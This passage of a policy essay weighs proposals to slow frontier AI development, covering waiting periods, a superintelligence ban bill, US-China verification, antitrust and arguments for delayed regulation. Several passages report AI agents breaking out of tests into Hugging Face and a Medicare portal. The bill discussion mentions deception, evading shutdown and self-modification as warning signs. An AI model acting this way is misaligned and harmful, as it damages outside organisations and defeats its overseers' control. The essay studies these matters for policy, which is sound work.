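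The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it lets researchers work 10 percent faster than its predecessor did. During a 14-day wait, they do work with the old model that would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so they lose 1.3 days. With a 90-day wait, they lose about 8 days. If the new model doubles their pace, the losses rise to 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect when models improve gradually and a large effect when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. It would also limit a fully automated loop to about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast the AI worked.

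But someone has to decide when a model is so much more capable that it must wait, and a company could split one large improvement into several small ones. The safety exemption is also hard to enforce, because research that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it a better research assistant too.

Dean Ball, who wrote *Iron Makes Iron* and works at OpenAI, fears that such policies treat any use of AI to improve AI as inherently harmful, although developers have long worked this way. He would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. That is a different aim from slowing development, though the debate often confuses the two. A rule about control would require a person to approve important decisions and would let development go as fast as people can responsibly supervise it. A waiting period limits speed even when supervision is good, but compliance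 is easier to check because a regulator only has to compare dates.

In his second essay, Amodei also proposes that an agency set capability thresholds, and that the government block the training or deployment of any model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he doesn't suggest where to set the thresholds. He prefers them to limits on computing power, which is easier to measure but a weaker indicator of what a model can do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory assessments and audits but asks what would happen to a company that treated them as a formality.

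### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for safe development. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

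Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the agency before developing a model and get its approval before releasing the model to the public. The agency would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means being dissolved.

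With penalties this severe, the definitions have to be clear. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The bill has two definitions of superintelligence.

- A system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call this artificial general intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released that model on the day Sanders announced the bill. The model's abilities are uneven, so the answer depends on which tasks a court considers and which humans it uses for comparison.
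- A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Nobody can test this directly. An agency would have to infer it from other abilities, such as breaking into computers or evading shutdown.

The bill also prohibits certain capabilities that it treats as warning signs of superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. Read literally, the last two could cover a program that bluffs at poker and a coding agent that edits its own software.

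Another prohibited capability is speeding up AI research substantially. METR estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A prosecutor could reasonably call that substantial, in which case models in use today would already be illegal. The speed-up also depends on who uses the model. The same model might help little at a firm with few chips and researchers, and a developer can't easily know in advance how much it will speed up research. The agency could make the ban workable by listing specific tests and scores, although it would have to replace the tests every few months.

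The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the agency issued its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that pace, the pause would last two and a half years. Companies would at least have a strong reason to help the agency finish.

Trump would almost certainly veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. A less drastic requirement could start sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the government could make US companies pace their development now, with little setup. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June suggests that the government can act quickly,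 but also that the legal basis might be weak.

### Would China catch up?

Amodei says halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Mathur reports that Amodei puts US companies 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If Chinese developers keep going, every month of delay in the United States shortens the American lead by a month. A complete stop of six weeks would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would eliminate even a 12-month lead, so his plan works only if China slows down too or the gap widens. He wants to widen it with tighter controls on chips and better protection against the copying of models. The month-for-month calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might progress more slowly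 if fewer new ones appeared. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, treats this problem as a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one case, both would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the player behind races ahead. Subversion ends if the player behind comes to see a disaster as more harmful, but reducing the supply of chips does not end it. If that is right, telling China what went wrong at OpenAI could do more for a joint slowdown than export controls would.

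The preprint also finds that agreement becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and a leader who believes this has little reason to accept any limit.

### Antitrust law and the cartel objection

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He has asked for an antitrust waiver.

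The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies because new ones couldn't bear the same burdens. It also questions the evaluators' independence and says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Companies that privately agreed to limit the pace of development could use the agreement to protect their profits. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection, but a newcomer would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

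A statute avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also provides a precedent for supervised cooperation. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But Congress wrote the act to increase production, so it would be an odd basis for an agreement to slow down.

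### Robin Hanson's objection

Today a slowdown would have to bind only a few companies in two countries. In a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that this won't last. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year (the range is threefold to thirtyfold). At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. As powerful AI becomes cheaper, more firms and countries can make, buy or rent it, and a regulator who wants to control AI of a given capability has to supervise all of them.

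The regulator could apply its rules only to the most powerful models at any time and exempt older ones. Hanson replies that this fails if the rules hold the leaders back, because everyone else then catches up. Suppose the leaders stop at a model that cost $1 billion to train, and the computation needed for that capability falls by two-thirds a year. After three years, anyone with $37 million could train an equally capable model. Hanson expects that regulation would eventually need something like a world government and might spread to most software and hardware, since no natural line separates AI from other programs.

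Hanson's argument is strong against a permanent ban, which would need ever wider surveillance to keep working. It is weaker against a delay of a year or two, during which the number of capable developers would grow but probably remain manageable. He also doubts that a delay would end on time, because he sees little reason to expect a breakthrough in controlling AI, and regulators could keep finding causes for concern. Legislators could address this by writing an expiry date into the law.

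He adds that people learn to control things by working with them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would teach us little about controlling it. This applies less to a slowdown in which companies study the models they already have. A reader of the post argues that a slowdown can help even without any breakthrough if haste makes companies careless. OpenAI missed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, which is consistent with this argument.

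### Politicians, other companies and Beijing

Trump rejects a slowdown. He has called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and at the UN he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, came out against slowing down two days before Amodei's first essay (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a model on its own, as Meta did, but that doesn't slow down companies that choose not to.

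China was suspicious too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reading is easy to understand, because Amodei demanded tighter chip controls.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Axios reported that on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build, but the channel could help lead to a limit if both sides used it to share evidence of AI systems out of control.

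Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement.

### What inspectors can see

An agreement with China would need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express compares this problem to nuclear arms control. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which countries could count by satellite. Amodei uses these agreements as a model for his speed limit, but satellites cannot detect AI self-improvement. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

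Governments can count the most advanced chips because only a few factories make them. Officials could record each sale and later check that the chips are where the owner says they are. The number of chips in a country limits how much training it can do. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a company needs about 32,000 chips to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, and those chips use tens of megawatts of power. A site that size is hard to hide, but chips that were smuggled, or bought before the records began, are harder to find.

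Inspectors inside a data centre can learn more by checking how the chips are connected and reading logs of the chips' activity. Pre-training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which answering customers' questions does not. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for a customer, which a program then grades. A country could therefore verify a delay like Anthropic's more easily than the pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August.

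Neither method reveals much about the research done between large training runs. In the example above, 1,000 chips perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is well below the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill but enough for many small experiments. An inspector who counts chips can't see an AI system propose a better algorithm, write the code for it or select training data. With such improvements, a country could keep exactly the number of chips it declared and still do more with them every year.

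An evaluator embedded in an AI company could see much of its research automation, because the work leaves traces in the company's code, logs and permissions. But China and the United States are very unlikely to let each other inspect their AI companies' code. They could more easily agree to limit large training runs, because inspectors can verify such limits without learning how a model works. Each country would then have to supervise AI research automation at home.

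## Is slower regulation sometimes better?

Slowing AI development would give lawmakers more time. Some critics want them to take more time anyway, because a hasty rule can itself do damage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but argues that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

### How early rules go wrong

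A rule written early can stay in force after the technology has changed. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of each one, at first carrying a red flag. Parliament wrote the law with heavy steam engines in mind, because they damaged roads and frightened horses. But the law also applied to the light motor cars that arrived decades later, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896.

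Rules can also favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for everyone. If a rule costs each company $5 million a year, that is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 25 percent for one with $20 million. The state laws on frontier AI largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. Colorado's AI law of 2024 covers many more businesses, including ordinary firms that use AI to decide who gets a job or a loan. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the law a rushed attempt that left lawmakers scrambling to fix their own mistakes.

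Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies without asking officials first. The alternative is the precautionary principle, under which they need approval beforehand. Thierer predicts in *Permissionless Innovation* that requiring approval by default would bring fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

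His position draws on an older argument about safety. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Reason quotes, wrote in 1988 that people who must know the outcome before they act can't act at all. Existing dangers then continue because nobody is allowed to test the remedies. For example, a rule that delays a safer car keeps people in more dangerous ones.

Trial and error works well when each trial is small and the person who runs it bears most of the loss. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, their errors affected organisations that had not agreed to any trial. These break-ins arguably meet Thierer's own test of a concrete threat, at least for rules on how companies contain their agents. They don't justify broad duties for every business that uses AI.

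### Dean Ball's case for audits without standards

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, applied a similar argument to automated AI research in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026). He expected an outcome between two extremes, both of which he considered possible. In the milder one, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the other, superintelligence follows within a few months to two years.

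Ball noted that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models and no rules on testing AI systems built by other AI systems. He nevertheless opposed such standards for the time being. He doubted that officials could design them well and thought a failed attempt would probably make the companies' practices worse. More advanced AI would also change which safeguards are possible and which are desirable. Even at his milder pace, a standard that took two years to write would appear 12 to 24 models later.

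But Ball did want someone to check the companies, so that the public would not have to trust them blindly. He proposed private auditors under public oversight, as in finance. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans, but he objected that neither law had a way to check whether companies followed their plans. He compared this to making Walmart publish its income without an auditor. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex that month led to a public argument about whether the company had complied with its own policy, and no trusted institution could settle it. Ball estimated that public companies pay their auditors less than 0.10 percent of revenue on average, though the figure came partly from an AI model's analysis. At that rate, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay less than $20 million.

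AI auditors lack common standards like the accounting standards that financial auditors use, so they would have to judge each company largely by its own safety plan, as in Illinois. Financial audits also needed more public control than they once had. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and Congress created a board to oversee auditors the following year.

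The events of summer 2026 weaken Ball's claim that trusting the companies on these details was the best available option. They don't prove that officials could write a good standard for aligning an automated researcher. But some useful rules need no expertise in alignment, such as a duty to stop a test when agents escape it, or to warn a computer's owner when an agent has broken into it. Ball's doubts apply much less to these rules than to an alignment standard.

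### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe that regulators have more time than the speed of AI development suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. Methods can improve quickly while the later stages take decades. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

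Electricity shows why new technologies spread slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after rebuilding their factories around production lines, reorganising the work and changing how they hired and trained people.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to introduce predictive tools slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was a good clue in the test data, but doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

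Slow adoption gives a regulator of medical AI time to see how the first hospitals use it before the rest follow, whereas a regulator of model development may have only months before the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They concede that adoption could be so fast that regulators intervene too late, but in 2025 they had seen no such case in high-stakes work.

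### How fast is adoption?

Many people were quick to try AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) reports that 40 percent of US employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 percent of students at an elite college had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The students already had the devices they needed and could use it for free.

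Such figures count an occasional user the same as someone who works with AI all day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

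Adoption also varies by sector. Health care tools that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely, whereas software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) presents a theoretical model of providers who earn money from having people review cases. Once AI is good enough to replace many of those reviews, each improvement costs the providers more in lost fees than it saves them. They then adopt AI in fewer cases than would be best for patients, and the gap widens as AI improves. The model shows how payment rules can slow adoption even when the technology is ready.

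These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor for most of the economy. But the delay is shortest in software development, which AI companies need to build the next model. A company that invents a method can start using it in its own research within weeks, without waiting for other industries to adopt it.

### Harm without wide adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They recommend building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their examples include paying people who report security flaws, helping schools and hospitals find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

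They prefer this to restricting models because they think others could build or download similar models within a few months. Keeping capabilities scarce for longer would require ever stricter controls on publication and research. The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of those limits, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

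A delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to repair their systems, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. But hospitals and small agencies have to install the repairs, so slow adoption often delays defenders but not attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far.

Companies' internal use of AI is harder to fit into their theory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of models that customers could not yet use. If the test counts as a deployment because the agents were acting on real computers, then a regulator of deployment has to look inside AI companies and loses the extra time that slow adoption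 was supposed to provide.

The AI Futures Project makes a broader objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that past limits on adoption no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, in institutions and the physical world, so better design can't remove them. The available evidence doesn't settle this dispute, but the two sides agree on some policies, including transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

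### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that if a technology might cause a disaster, society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

1. A new technology makes every sector of the economy more productive over time. There is a chance that it is dangerous, and if so, the disaster comes at an unknown date.
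2. A sector that uses the technology when disaster strikes may be unable to go back to the old one. It then suffers continuing damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become.
3. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Society learns this even if few sectors use it.
4. A sector should therefore adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The least vulnerable sectors go first.

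In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that the new technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The damage in a sector is one to five times what the technology produces there. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what share of sectors should ideally have adopted the new technology if no disaster has happened.

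| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Best adoption if it improves 2.6% a year | Best adoption if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Faster progress eventually justifies slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if a disaster occurs, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little of their value. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

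In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, as in Anderson's account of insecure software. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely but bar it from the most dangerous sectors until it had proved relatively safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose the figures for illustration, not as a timetable for AI, and warn that the conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. If early use taught society things it couldn't learn otherwise, a few sectors should experiment sooner. If regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption could be best. The model also takes the speed of development as given, so it doesn't show whether companies should build better AI more slowly.

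Its most doubtful assumption for AI may be that people would notice a disaster if one happened. No Australian agency noticed the intrusion into the Medicare portal until OpenAI reported it. If there were an even chance that nobody would recognise the disaster, 20 years without a recognised one would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20 percent to only 15 percent, compared with 8 percent in the table.

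### Delaying the technology or delaying the rule

The same reasoning can justify waiting to regulate. A rule may also turn out to be harmful after companies and officials have organised their work around it, and legislators may then be unable to repeal it.

Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of being good and bringing $10 million a year, and a 40 percent chance of being bad and costing $8 million a year. After one year, everyone will know which it is, whether or not the rule is in force. If legislators act now and can't change the rule for ten years, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = $28 million. If they wait a year and pass the rule only if it is good, the expected benefit over the same ten years is 0.6 × 90 = $54 million.

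| Assumption | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rule stays in force for ten years | $28 million | $54 million |
| Legislators can repeal a bad rule after a year | $56.8 million | $54 million |
| The rule stays for ten years, and the first year brings a 10% chance of a $500 million disaster that only a good rule would prevent | $8 million | $4 million |

Waiting is better in the first case but worse in the other two. The choice depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to reverse, and on how much harm could happen during the wait. The case for acting early is stronger if the rule has an expiry date or can be revised, or if someone might steal a model or release it for download.

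The example also assumes that lawmakers learn while they wait. They may learn little about AI used inside companies unless a law requires reports. Unlike a detailed safety standard, a reporting duty produces the information that would justify a later rule, and legislators can repeal it fairly easily. Hiring people who can test models has similar advantages. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the high stakes and deep uncertainty justify building this capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

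### The law that already applies

AI companies are still subject to existing law while new rules wait. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, liability after harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Courts can apply old principles to new technology. In 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and no statute required them to. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

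| Law | Failures it reaches | When it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless tests or releases that injure people or damage property | Mostly after harm | The victim has to prove carelessness and often can't recover purely financial losses |
| Consumer protection | Misleading safety claims and unfair practices | Sometimes before harm | A company that promises little can break few promises |
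| EU Product Liability Directive | Defective software that injures people, damages property or destroys private data | After harm | Businesses can't claim compensation |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Insecure digital products | Before sale and while the maker supports the product | Many online services fall outside it |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive would help someone injured by a faulty AI medical device, but not Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim. It also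 doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses.

The Cyber Resilience Act intervenes earlier, so it directly addresses the rushed software releases that Anderson described. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of digital products to design them securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Those duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules didn't change either date.

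The act would apply to an AI program that people install on their computers. It may not cover a model that customers reach only through a website, or a research model that its developer never sells. Even where the act applies, it concerns the product's own security, and a model that is well protected against intruders can still break into someone else's network.

None of these laws limits how quickly a company may automate its research, or tells a regulator that it has done so.

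### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that the burden of relying on old laws grows over time. This "regulatory debt" builds up when a government applies laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing suitable ones. The idea comes from "technical debt," a term the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting its code. Software engineers take on technical debt when they use shortcuts to meet a deadline. A shortcut can be reasonable, but every feature built on top of it takes more work, until the engineers have to stop and fix the underlying code.

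American privacy law is the main example. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that there should be no secret databases, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that organisations should use data only for its original purpose. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. It later passed narrow laws, often after a scandal. One protects video rental records because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet became commercial, the Federal Trade Commission had to fill the gap with its general power over unfair or deceptive practices.

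Congress has had half a century to pass a general privacy law and still has not done so. That history is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers will use a delay to write a better law, but it is weaker evidence against a short delay with a fixed end. Ramzanali and Lenhart's metaphor can also obscure the value of old laws, such as those that let California sue OpenAI without waiting for a new statute.

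Ramzanali and Lenhart count the recent state laws on frontier AI as part of the debt because they cover only a few developers and leave the markets for data, cloud computing and search unchanged. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety tests, transparency, competition and data protection. An agency would address more of the causes than another narrow law, but it would take longer. If it moved at the pace of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it would need two and a half years to issue its main rules, and existing law would have to serve until then.
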